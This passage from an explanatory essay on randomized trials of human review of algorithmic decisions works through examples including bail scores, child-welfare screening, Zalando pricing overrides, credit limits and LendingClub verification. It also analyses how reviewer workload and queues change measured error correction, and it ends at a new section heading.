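The trial may also have violated the assumption that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the score too, and its recommendation covered how closely to supervise defendants after release. If judges followed that advice, the score could have changed how defendants behaved without changing who got bail.

The randomized comparison is between a judge's decisions with and without a score. It doesn't measure how much a judge's review improves on using the score alone, which is what an agency considering human review wants to know.

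### Bounding a process that nobody ran

Ben-Michael and colleagues get closer to answering that question by setting limits on how well the score would have performed alone, though they can't calculate its performance exactly.

Judges did not see the score in 943 cases. The judge and the score agreed in 659 of them, so those cases can't contribute to any difference between the two. In 195 cases, the score recommended bail but the judge chose a signature bond, so the court saw how the person behaved. In the other 89, the judge set bail when the score recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved on one. The limits come from assuming first that none of these 89 people would have offended, and then that all of them would have.

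Suppose, for illustration, that 59 of the 195 people went on to offend, the same 30% rate as among everyone released without the score. The table shows how many more errors the score would then make than the judge.

| | None of the 89 would offend | All 89 would offend |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient errors | 59 fewer | 30 more |
| Harsh errors | 47 more | 136 more |
| All errors | 12 fewer | 166 more |

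The score imposes bail on more harmless people than the judge does, even under the assumption that most favours the score. But its total error rate could be from 1.3 percentage points lower than the judge's to 17.6 points higher.

The other arm of the trial helps narrow this range. Judges who saw the score set bail against its recommendation in 7.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% without the score. They therefore released more of the people the score would have released, and the court could see how those people behaved. Because of random assignment, any assumption about the unseen cases must fit the results from both arms. In this example, the range would shrink from 19 points wide to 15 or less.

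The published results follow a similar pattern. When the outcome is a new crime, the score alone makes significantly more harsh errors than judges do, but its total error rate is significantly higher only for non-white arrestees. The abstract's conclusion that replacing the judge leads to worse classification is therefore based mainly on unnecessary bail. Someone who worried much more about crime than about unnecessary bail could reasonably find the evidence inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that judges are clearly better if a harsh error is at least 1.78 times as bad as a lenient one. At lower weights the comparison is ambiguous, and the score alone is not clearly better at any weight they tried.

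They also compared decisions based on the score alone with those of judges who had seen it, the comparison closest to human review, and the results were similar. An agency where a person already decides every case could use this method to assess an algorithm before letting it decide alone, if the agency can calculate what the algorithm would have decided in past cases. The researchers applied the method to Llama 3, a language model that is now several generations old, and found that it too would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. But the method compares only the accuracy of decisions, not the other effects of removing the judge.

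### Child protection: fewer injuries, with people in both arms

Outcomes were easier to observe in a Colorado trial. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The researchers linked the 4,681 children in the trial to statewide hospital records, so they could follow the children whether or not anyone investigated the reports about them.

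Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, a drop of about 0.03 admissions per child from 0.17. Taken alone, this result is suggestive (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available but may not have used it in all of them, so these are effects of access to the score, not of using it.

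The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. To find out whether they chose better, Grimon and Mills reasoned much as Ben-Michael and colleagues did. Nobody can observe how an investigated child would have fared without the investigation, but random assignment makes the total harm that children would suffer without investigations the same, on average, in both arms. Among children the teams didn't investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available (a result just short of the usual 5% significance level). If these children were at lower risk, the investigated children must have been at higher risk. Since teams investigated about 30% of cases, the investigated children's risk would be about 0.06 × 70 / 30 = 0.14 standard deviations higher.

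This inference assumes that access to the score didn't help the uninvestigated children in some other way. Some of their families received a visit or voluntary services, and better targeting of that help could also have reduced harm. Investigations found injuries more often when the team had access to the score, which supports the inference more directly.

The 21% doesn't measure the benefit of human review, because people made the decisions in both arms. An arm in which the algorithm acted alone was legally impossible, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They assumed that the algorithm would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, and compared its selections with the decisions of teams that hadn't seen the score. Where the algorithm and the team agreed, Grimon and Mills used the child's actual outcome. Where only the team had chosen to investigate, they assumed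 that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. Where only the algorithm would have selected the child, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation reduces harm.

Children did better when teams had the score than in this simulation, unless the benefit of an investigation was implausibly large. But the difference was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that people with the algorithm would outperform the algorithm alone. The simulation favored the algorithm, which gives that conclusion some support, but the data don't rule out that the algorithm alone would do better.

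A separate comparison suggests that requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children would add little. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above it when they could. Teams that could see the score had apparently already found many of the children such a requirement is meant to protect.

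The simulated algorithm is also a poor substitute for one designed to decide cases, because the score uses a family's history but not the allegation that prompted the call. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would probably get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. The agency left the allegation out partly to remind workers that their judgement mattered, so the design guaranteed that workers would have something to add.

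## Selection into review

So far, caseworkers in the running example have read every claim in the review arm. But reviewers' time is limited, so many agencies use a rule that flags some claims for human review and lets the rest through, as DWP does with requests for advances. Caseworkers may not read every flagged claim, and they change only some of the claims they read. An agency can average the effect of review over all claims, flagged claims, claims read or claims changed, and the results can differ twentyfold for the same work.

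### Four sets of claims

Suppose the lottery again assigns 10,000 claims to each arm, and the algorithm is wrong on 1,000 of them. This time a routing rule flags 2,000 claims in the review arm, including 600 of the errors. Caseworkers read 1,500 of the flagged claims and change 500 outputs, catching 400 errors and introducing 100. The other 500 flagged claims reach their deadline unread, and the algorithm's output stands.

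| Set of claims | Number of claims | Algorithm's errors | Net correction | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the review arm | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 points | 40% |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 600 | 15 points | 67% |
| Read | 1,500 | 500 | 20 points | 80% |
| Changed | 500 | 400 | 60 points | 100% |

All the rows use the same 400 caught errors and 300 fewer wrong decisions but divide them by different totals. The 100% in the bottom row is the same artefact that arises when a panel judges only overrides.

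The final error rates are still 10% and 7%, as they were when caseworkers read everything, so the agency can't tell from the trial alone how much the routing rule contributes to the result. For that it needs to break down the capture rate. The rule flags 60% of the errors and caseworkers catch 67% of those, or 40% of all errors. A rule that flagged 90% of the errors, combined with caseworkers who caught 44% of them, would give the same 40%. Under the present rule, caseworkers who caught every flagged error would still catch only 60% of all errors.

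The 15 points among flagged claims also don't show what would happen if caseworkers read every claim. The algorithm is wrong on only 400 of the 8,000 unflagged claims, so review could lower the error rate there by at most 5 points.

The right comparison for flagged claims is with the claims that the same rule would flag in the automated-only arm. There, 30% of decisions are wrong, compared with 15% of the decisions on flagged claims after review. Comparing flagged claims with unflagged ones in the same arm would be misleading, as it would at DWP. Only 5% of the unreviewed decisions are wrong, so review would appear to triple the error rate.

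Reviewers' choices determine which claims are in the lower rows of the table, and this can distort an average. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to lend and on what terms, and a loan officer interviews the applicant and decides. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit on the officers' terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' terms produced less profit, by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

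But this average covers only the loans that officers approved. If the AI recommended a loan and the officer refused it, the application isn't in the data, and neither is any loss that the refusal prevented. The 0.5% therefore doesn't measure the effect of having officers review applications. The company's override rate also covers only approved loans. Officers had overruled a recommendation to refuse on 61% of them, but these overrides could be a much smaller share of all applications.

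### Dividing by the share reviewed

An agency that knows only the overall effect can sometimes work out the effect on reviewed claims. The overall effect is a weighted average:

overall effect = (share flagged × effect on flagged claims) + (share unflagged × effect on unflagged claims)

If assignment to the review arm makes no difference to unflagged claims, the second term is zero. Dividing both sides by the share flagged gives

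effect on flagged claims = overall effect / share flagged = −3 / 0.2 = −15 points

Economists call the assumption that the second term is zero an *exclusion restriction*. It is plausible when the outcome is whether the decision was right, because the algorithm's output stands for unflagged claims in both arms. It can easily fail for other outcomes. Suppose the routing step delays every claim in the review arm by a day, which pushes 40 unflagged claimants into rent arrears, while review keeps 100 flagged claimants out of arrears. The overall effect is 60 fewer claimants in arrears, or −0.6 points. Dividing by the flagged share, 0.2, gives −3 points, but the true effect on flagged claims is −5 points.

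Attributing the effect to a smaller set of claims requires stronger assumptions. Dividing the effect by the 15% of claims that caseworkers read gives −20 points per claim read, but only if flagging a claim has no effect when nobody reads it. This assumption fails for arrears if unread claims wait in a queue until their deadline. Dividing by the 5% that caseworkers changed gives −60 points, but also assumes that reading a claim without changing it has no effect, which was not true in the German bank study.

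If the agency runs the routing rule in both arms and records the flags, it can compare the 2,000 flagged claims in the review arm with the 2,000 in the automated-only arm instead of dividing, provided that the flags depend only on information from before the lottery. This comparison doesn't need the exclusion restriction, and its standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the ratio, which includes the chance variation among 8,000 claims that nobody reviewed. The agency can then test the exclusion restriction by comparing the unflagged claims in the two arms, since their outcomes should be the same on average if the restriction holds. It can't do this for the claims that caseworkers read, because nobody knows which claims in the automated-only arm they would have read.

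When caseworkers also read some claims in the automated-only arm, the divisor is the difference between the shares of claims they read in the two arms. In the team leader example, caseworkers read all the claims in the review arm and 2% of those in the automated-only arm. The effect of assignment was −2 points, so the ratio is −2 / (1 − 0.02), or about −2.04 points. This is the average effect on the 98% of claims that caseworkers read only because of the lottery. It is smaller than the full effect of −3 points because it leaves out claims like those the team leader picked, which were all algorithmic errors and so gained the most from review.

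### Zalando: blocking managers' prices

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, in which dilution and selection both matter. Each week an algorithm chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialize in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a lower price. They may know about a trend that isn't in the algorithm's data, but they set the same discount in every country, which doesn't account for differences in demand between countries.

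In both experiments, managers proposed overrides as usual, and the company blocked them for randomly chosen clusters of similar products. Assigning whole clusters reduced the risk that shoppers would switch from a product in one group to a close substitute in the other. The products with blocked overrides are the automated-only arm, so if blocking raises profit, the overrides were reducing it.

To limit commercial risk, the first experiment included only the half of overrides that a forecast ranked as worse. The forecast compared the expected profit margin at the algorithm's price with the margin at the manager's price. The experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries over 15 days. Blocking the overrides raised prices by about a third, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%.

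That percentage is so large partly because these products would have earned little at the managers' prices. Huelden and colleagues split them into two groups by predicted quality, and one group would have made a loss overall. Fifteen days is also too short to show what happens to unsold stock. Managers told the researchers that they often cut prices to clear excess stock, so some of the cost of blocking them might appear only at the end of the season.

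The second experiment blocked every override for 13 days. It covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, or around five million product-country pairs. About 7% of the pairs had an approved override. The table shows the effect of blocking, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Products | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| All products | −3.7% (−8 to 1) | −3.6% (−9 to 2) |
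| Products with an override | −38.1% (−46 to −30) | −12.7% (−29 to 4) |
| Override predicted to be in the worse half | −20.9% (−28 to −14) | +10.5% (−9 to 30) |
| Override predicted to be in the better half | −51.2% (−62 to −41) | −32.1% (−54 to −11) |

The two experiments are consistent because they averaged over different sets of overrides. The first tested overrides that were forecast to do badly. The second also blocked the better ones, which reduced profit on those products by about a third and offset any gain from blocking the rest. Averaging over the whole range diluted the result further, since about 93% of pairs had no override to block. The lack of a significant effect on total profit therefore doesn't show that the overrides were harmless or useless. The interval for all products includes a 9% loss of profit, which would be a lot of money for a company of Zalando's size.

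The paper's abstract says that some interventions were harmful and others helpful, and the bottom two rows support the claim about helpful ones better than the claim about harmful ones. Blocking the better overrides clearly reduced profit, but the gain from blocking the worse ones could be chance. Huelden and colleagues suggest that this group was too small to give a significant result, but that can't be the whole explanation. The interval's upper end is 30%, far below the 237% in the first experiment, which tested overrides from the same half of the ranking. The discounts were smaller in the second experiment, where blocking them raised prices by only about 15%, and the products may have had higher profits to begin with. The forecast seems to separate better overrides from worse ones, but the benefit of blocking the worse ones evidently varies a great deal.

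Chance differences between the groups also affect the estimate for products with an override. During the second experiment, profit on these products was about 30% lower in the group where the company blocked overrides. It had already been 22% lower in that group during the preceding two weeks, a gap that could have arisen by chance. The researchers then compared how much each group's profit had changed from its earlier level (*difference-in-differences*), which reduced the estimated fall to 13%.

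The dilution of a percentage change depends on the affected products' share of the total, not their number. Overrides accounted for about 7% of Zalando's daily prices but 15% of its revenue. A 38% fall in revenue on those products should therefore reduce total revenue by about 6% (0.15 × 38%). The experiment's estimate of 3.7% is compatible with this, given its margin of error.

Prices are where dividing by the share goes badly wrong. If blocking had affected only products with an override, a rise of about 15% on 7% of products would have raised the average price by roughly 1%. The average price actually fell by 0.3%. Huelden and colleagues believe that the algorithm was balancing the overall price level, so when the company blocked the managers' discounts, it made other products cheaper. Dividing −0.3% by 7% gives about −4%, which has the wrong sign, since blocking made the overridden products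 considerably more expensive. (Products with an override also make up only about 2% of the daily observations in the researchers' data, and dividing by that share would give an even larger fall.)

The exclusion restriction failed here because assignment lowered the prices of products that no manager had overridden. The comparison across all products measures the whole effect of blocking overrides because it includes these price cuts, which the comparison among overridden products omits.

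### Permission to adjust a credit score

Zalando knew which prices managers had tried to change. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, had no such record in their experiment with 428 companies that sell goods on credit. The companies used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network scores how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of the companies a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. An email invited these companies to use the slider if they had private information about a customer, and the platform offered them a webinar. (Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.)

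The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the gap between the amount lent and the recommended limit. Companies without the slider also departed from the limits. Some companies required strict adherence, while others let staff deviate or ask a senior manager for approval. When the researchers assigned the groups, the gap averaged about 51% in both. After the launch, it grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge, and has no automated-only arm.

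Over the next two months, defaults fell 13% more in the slider group than in the control group. The improvement came mainly from lending to private firms without social media accounts, which the algorithm probably had the least information about. Where several lenders competed for a customer, the slider made payment performance worse. Orders grew much faster at companies with the slider, so some of these companies may have accepted more risk to win business.

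Costello and colleagues compared the groups as the lottery had assigned them, whether or not a company used the slider, so their results measure the effect of *offering* discretion. The effect of using it is almost the same at the company level, because 99% of companies with the slider departed noticeably further from the recommendations in the first month, and dividing by 0.99 barely changes the estimate.

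The trial doesn't measure the effect of adjusting an individual customer's limit. The average company had more than 7,000 customers, and nobody knows which limits it adjusted. Even with a complete record, dividing the slider's effect by the share of limits adjusted wouldn't give a valid estimate, because the adjustments seem to have affected other customers too. The slider didn't detectably change companies' total lending, so they seem to have lent more to some customers by lending less to others. Zalando's price changes similarly affected items whose prices nobody had deliberately changed.

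The email might also have prompted staff to watch their customers more closely, including those whose limits they didn't change. The researchers asked some companies whether staffing, hours or incentives had changed. Seven replied, and the researchers found no sign of changes in staffing or incentives, but seven replies are weak evidence about hundreds of companies. Another analysis accounted for how far each loan departed from the recommendation and gave similar results. But lenders chose those departures themselves, so random assignment doesn't rule out other differences between the loans they adjusted and the loans they didn't.

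### Verification at LendingClub

Even when cases are selected for review at random, "review" may include more than a person's judgement. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses data from 2007 to 2020 on LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. LendingClub selected some borrowers at random for verification, which the researchers treat as human review of the algorithm's decision. They compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

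Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates. The extra interest also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the rate the algorithm had assigned. Higher rates can cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, so the researchers used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate that effect from better prediction. They conclude that the extra interest mostly reflected risks reviewers had spotted and the algorithm had missed. In their view, people and the algorithm had the same information but processed it differently.

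That explanation doesn't fit well with the platform's own description of verification. According to LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source*, applicants may have to send in payslips or tax forms, which the algorithm wouldn't have seen when it first assessed the applicants. LendingClub may also check an applicant's income electronically through another company, so a borrower can be verified without a person exercising any judgement about the loan. The page says that an unsatisfactory response can lead to a refusal or a request for more information, and it doesn't mention a higher interest rate.

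Random selection is only one of four reasons LendingClub gives for verifying a loan. The others are something in the applicant's credit profile or application, conflicting or unusual information, and suspected fraud. The platform says it primarily targets loans in these four situations and has verified 69.6% of the loans it has issued since 2008, but it doesn't give the share it picked at random. Woo and colleagues describe the variation in verification as quasi-random and rely on exact matching to make the groups comparable.

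Matching works only if the recorded profiles include whatever prompted the verification. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have identical recorded profiles, but 200 of them state an income that looks too high for their job. LendingClub verifies all 200, plus 100 of the others at random. If 16% of the suspicious borrowers default and 10% of the rest do, the default rate is 14% among verified borrowers and 10% among unverified ones, even if verification has no effect on defaults. Comparing only the 100 randomly selected borrowers with the 700 unverified ones would avoid this problem.

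It would still not separate the effect of the documents from that of the reviewer. Refusals complicate the comparison further, as they did in the car-loan experiment. Verified borrowers in the data have passed a check that some applicants fail, which would tend to make them safer than unverified borrowers and so hide some of the risk that verification uncovers.

A lender could separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the reviewer's judgement by randomly splitting the applicants it selects for verification into two groups, in a second lottery. For one group, software would add the verified income to the application and rerun the algorithm. For the other, a person would see the same documents and the algorithm's new output, and could change the rate or refuse the loan. The difference in profit per application between the groups would be the effect of adding a person when both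 have the documents.

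## How workload changes what the trial measures

A caseworker who spends ten minutes on one claim has ten minutes less for the rest, so sending one more claim to review affects the claims already there. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes this constraint as an inequality in which the number of outputs to review, multiplied by the time each one needs, can't exceed the reviewer time available. An agency that sends more claims than its reviewers have time for has to shorten the reviews, leave some claims unread or let the queue grow. The result of a trial therefore depends on the *review share*, the fraction of all cases that go to human review at a given time.

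### Reviewing half the claims or all of them

Suppose the agency in the running example has 1,000 reviewer hours for its 20,000 claims. In the trial, half the claims go to review, so caseworkers have 6 minutes per reviewed claim. If the agency then sends every claim to the same caseworkers, they have 3 minutes per claim. (Court staff who check default judgments typically spend about four minutes per case, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*.) Suppose also that the shorter reviews lower the capture rate from 50% to 30%, while caseworkers still introduce errors in 2% of the claims they review.

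| | Half reviewed | All reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per reviewed claim | 6 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 500 | 600 |
| Errors introduced | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions prevented | 300 | 200 |
| Net correction among reviewed claims | 3 points | 1 point |

Reviewing twice as many claims prevents fewer wrong decisions, because the second 10,000 reviews add 100 catches and 200 new errors.

To keep the two situations apart, write Y(review; s) for a claim's outcome if it goes to review when the review share is s, and Y(automated; s) for its outcome if it doesn't. The pathway effect at review share s is

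E[Y(review; s) − Y(automated; s)]

which is −3 points at s = 0.5. The effect of reviewing everything instead of nothing is

E[Y(review; 1) − Y(automated; 0)]

which is 9% − 10% = −1 point. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) calls this second quantity the average global-intervention effect, and lists "general-equilibrium effect" and "all-or-nothing effect" among its other names. A half-and-half trial identifies the first quantity but not the second, however many claims it includes, because no caseworker in it ever works at the 3-minute pace.

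To get from one to the other, the agency needs an assumption about how capture depends on time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people checking AI output, assume that the probability of missing an error after r minutes of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the probability with no review, p∞ is a floor that no amount of review gets below, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. If the floor is zero and nobody catches anything in zero minutes, a 50% capture rate at 6 minutes implies about 29% at 3 minutes, close to the 30% in the example. If 40% of errors are beyond any caseworker, the same formula gives 36%, and full review would achieve about 1.6 points.

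With a floor of zero, the agency would do best by reviewing about 8,400 claims, which would prevent 304 wrong decisions. That is only four more than the 300 it prevents by reviewing 10,000, so the trial's review share is close to the best one.

### Queues and the size of a trial

Caseworkers might instead take their usual 6 minutes and let the other claims wait. Boutilier, Jónasson, Li and Yoeli modelled trials in which a limited staff provides a service on demand, using health-support programmes as examples. People in the treatment group ask for help, and wait if the staff are busy. While the staff have time to spare, one more participant barely affects the others. Once enrolment passes a threshold, waits lengthen and the programme's average effect shrinks faster and faster.

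Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula that shows why waits grow so abruptly. If cases arrive at random and a single reviewer handles them one at a time, then

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

where ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that the work takes up and c² measures how much review times vary. If reviews average 6 minutes and c² is 1, the average wait is 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 114 minutes at 95%. An increase of less than a fifth in the number of cases has made the wait almost five times as long. At 100% the queue never stops growing.

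Because workload changes what the trial measures, it undermines the usual advice to enrol more subjects if a trial is too small. Suppose caseworkers can read 2,000 claims before the deadline, and the algorithm's output stands for any claims they don't reach. This example is cruder than the model of Boutilier and colleagues, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Claims in each arm | Claims read | Pathway effect | Chance of detecting it |
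|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −3 points | 67% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | −3 points | 93% |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | −1.5 points | 64% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | −0.75 points | 36% |

Doubling the number of claims cuts the standard error by a factor of about 1.4, but once caseworkers are at their limit, it also halves the effect, which makes the effect harder to distinguish from chance. Boutilier and colleagues therefore advise choosing staffing and enrolment together. They also recommend reporting service levels, such as how long people waited, because two trials with the same protocol can reach different results if one was short of staff. For the same reason, a programme that works in a small trial may be less effective when it expands.

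Most of this carries over to human review, since claims compete for caseworkers much as patients compete for support staff. But caseworkers can keep a queue short by reading faster, so waiting times stay low while the capture rate falls. A trial of human review should therefore report minutes per claim and the share of claims nobody read, as well as waiting times.

The effect of a heavier workload depends on whether reviewers read fewer cases or judge each one less carefully. If caseworkers read 10,000 of the 20,000 claims for 6 minutes each and skip the rest, net correction is 1.5 points over all claims, compared with 1 point if they read every claim for 3 minutes. In a simulation with AI models as auditors, *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (2026) found that heavier loads sharply reduced the share of cases the auditors reached but barely affected how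 well they judged the ones they read. Having them take the riskiest cases first, instead of in order of arrival, raised coverage from 66% to 92% with no extra capacity. Their catch rate rose from 56% to 79%, though that increase could be chance (p = 0.092). Human reviewers' judgment may suffer more under pressure than the models' did.

Reviewers can also decide which cases deserve attention. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an output is worth checking only if its probability of being wrong exceeds θ / (κK), where K is the loss from a missed error and θ is the value of a unit of reviewer time. A busier queue raises θ because each minute of checking delays other work. In one numerical example, risky outputs become more common, which makes the queue busier and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. It is then rational for the reviewer to skip checking an output that has a 25% chance of being wrong,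 so skipping it doesn't imply laziness or misplaced trust.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones, and 99 seconds on those in the AI's "safety net" category. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, 56.7% of the total, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. The published averages imply that those examinations took up roughly 43% of the radiologists' reading time. The researchers' calculation doesn't show what radiologists would have found if they had spent that time on the remaining cases.

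### Evidence from patents, code and scans

The best field evidence on reviewers' time comes from American patent examiners. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they set out grounds for rejecting it. Caseworkers who review an algorithm's output are in a similar position, because the output stands unless they find a reason to change it.

The Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the pay grades. For artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions across 1.4 million applications. Cutting the time roughly in half raised the share of applications granted by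 9 to 19 percentage points. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less.

Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners probably didn't get easier applications. Two of the promotions also gave examiners more authority to sign off their own work, but the others changed only review time and pay. The study's main weakness is that nobody re-examined the patents to establish the correct decisions. Frakes and Wasserman infer that some patents were invalid by assuming that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. The data are old, but the time pressure seems to have lasted. In focus groups held by the congressional watchdog GAO (2025), nearly 50 examiners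 said they prioritize the number of applications they review over the quality of the review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment.

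On these figures, the number of changes with a human comment rose by about two-thirds while their share nearly halved. A manager who counted comments would have thought review was expanding.

The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. The lost review may not have been achieving much, or automated review, which spread from about 19% of changes to 84% over the same period, may have caught what people no longer looked for. He and colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a reversal. Since nobody randomized the workload, the study is better evidence of what reviewers drop when they are busy than of how many errors get through as a result.

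*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who double their reading rate make 25% more errors of omission. If that held for the caseworkers, the share of the algorithm's errors they miss would rise from 50% to 62.5%, and full review would achieve a net correction of 1.75 points instead of 1. This is a rough guide at best, because reading scans is very different from reviewing benefit claims.

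*What's in a Queue?* (2026), an experiment on how people work through a queue of jobs, found no clear relation between workload and error rates, which ranged from 10.2% to 13.1% (p = 0.59). However, the experiment measured workload by the time since the last job arrived, which reflects how pressing the queue feels more than how much time people have. Participants also improved between the first round and the fourth, as their average time per job fell from 28.4 to 14.2 seconds and their error rate fell from 23.1% to 7.1%. Caseworkers who see twice as many claims also get twice the practice, so an agency can't assume that faster caseworkers are less accurate.

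### Bias or part of the answer?

Whether workload distorts the trial's result depends on how the agency will staff the policy afterwards. If it plans to keep reviewing half the claims with the same staff, 3 points is the right estimate for the claims it reviews, and should include the effects of skimming and queueing. The estimate also holds if the agency reviews every claim but pays for another 1,000 hours, provided the new caseworkers are as good as the old ones. If it sends all the claims to the existing staff, 3 points is three times the actual effect. A trial can also underestimate the effect. An agency that borrows two busy employees for a pilot, but would hire an adequate team for the full policy, may reject a policy that would have worked.

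An agency that already knows it will review every claim with its existing staff can run the trial at the future workload. It would give the 10,000 claims in the review arm only 500 of the 1,000 reviewer hours, leaving caseworkers 3 minutes per claim. The trial would then find a reduction of about 1 point. This design is cheap, and I think it should be the default for a pilot meant to predict a rollout. It reproduces the time pressure but misses some other effects of reviewing a larger share of claims, such as changes in how much caseworkers trust the algorithm.

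If the agency hasn't decided on a review share, it can randomize the share itself. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines trials that show a judge an algorithm's prediction in some cases but not others. In its capacity model, a judge becomes less likely to follow a "high risk" prediction after seeing more of them, which is another form of interference. Raji and Liu point to two-level designs, which economists use for job-seeker programmes. Researchers randomly assign a treatment share to each group, in this case each decision-maker, and then randomize cases within the group.

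The agency could, for example, randomly assign its offices to review 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of claims, with the same reviewer hours per incoming claim at every office. Comparing the 100% offices with the 0% offices gives the effect of reviewing everything instead of nothing, and results from the 25% and 50% offices show where the benefit starts to fall. This design gives less precise estimates, because precision depends more on the number of offices than on the number of claims. An agency with six offices would learn little from it, even if those offices handled a million claims.

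Agencies that already rank cases by need have another option. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes randomizing which priority queue a case joins, with the probabilities set so that urgent cases still tend to go first. Staff work through the queues as usual, and chance partly determines who gets served before capacity runs out. So far the method measures the effect of being served, but not the effect of being served sooner, so it would miss the harm from a late payment.

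### What a count of catches leaves out

In the running example, full review raised the number of caught errors from 500 to 600, but the capture rate fell from 50% to 30%. Neither rate measures only the caseworkers' skill, because the same people produced both with different amounts of time per claim. A capture rate of 50% means little unless the agency also reports that caseworkers spent 6 minutes on each claim.

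Correcting errors also takes time. *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision on the Accuracy of Admission Medication* describes pharmacists who checked lists of patients' medicines that students had compiled. Before the students had peer supervision, a pharmacist corrected 1.5 errors per list and took 23 minutes. Afterwards, a pharmacist corrected 0.9 errors and took 11 minutes. The pharmacists caught fewer errors because there were fewer to catch, so judging them by errors caught would make their performance appear to decline. They also had 12 more minutes per patient for other work.

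The agency must also take its 1,000 reviewer hours from other work. Suppose it takes them from the appeals desk, where each appeal needs two hours. The desk then decides 500 fewer appeals, and if 40% of those would have succeeded, 200 claimants are left with wrong decisions for longer. The log of caught errors doesn't include these claimants. The trial may not show the harm either, because claimants from both arms appeal to the same desk and the delay affects both arms about equally. Comparing offices that have review with offices that don't would reveal the harm if each office handles its own appeals.

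Catching errors can also save time, since an error that gets past review may come back as a complaint or an appeal. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, checking takes half an hour, 15% of outputs still contain an error afterward, and each of these errors takes about 2.3 hours on average to repair. If a caseworker spends ten minutes catching such an error, the office saves time overall.

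Heavy workloads can also lead an agency to stop checking its decisions for errors. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* found that Britain's Home Office had sacrificed routine quality checks on interviews and decisions to clear a backlog of asylum claims. Withdrawn claims made up 22% of all decisions since June 2022, and only one had gone through formal quality assurance. *NAO report highlights asylum system failings* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the National Audit Office later concluded that faster processing had sometimes reduced quality. An agency that drops its checks when it is busiest will have reference answers only from its quieter months, when reviewers had the most time for each case.

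## How reviewers change under a review policy

A capture rate also depends on the reviewers' history with the algorithm, such as how many of its outputs they have seen and how often it was wrong. Suppose the caseworkers in the running example catch 60% of the algorithm's errors in the first month. They notice that it is usually right and read less closely, and by the sixth month they catch only 40%. They introduce errors in 2% of claims throughout, so review lowers the rate of wrong decisions by 4 percentage points in the first month and by 2 points in the sixth.

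If capture falls steadily, a six-month trial measures an average of 3 points, as in the original example. An agency that keeps its review desk open for years afterwards should plan on 2 points, or less if capture is still falling.

### Four effects of repeated exposure

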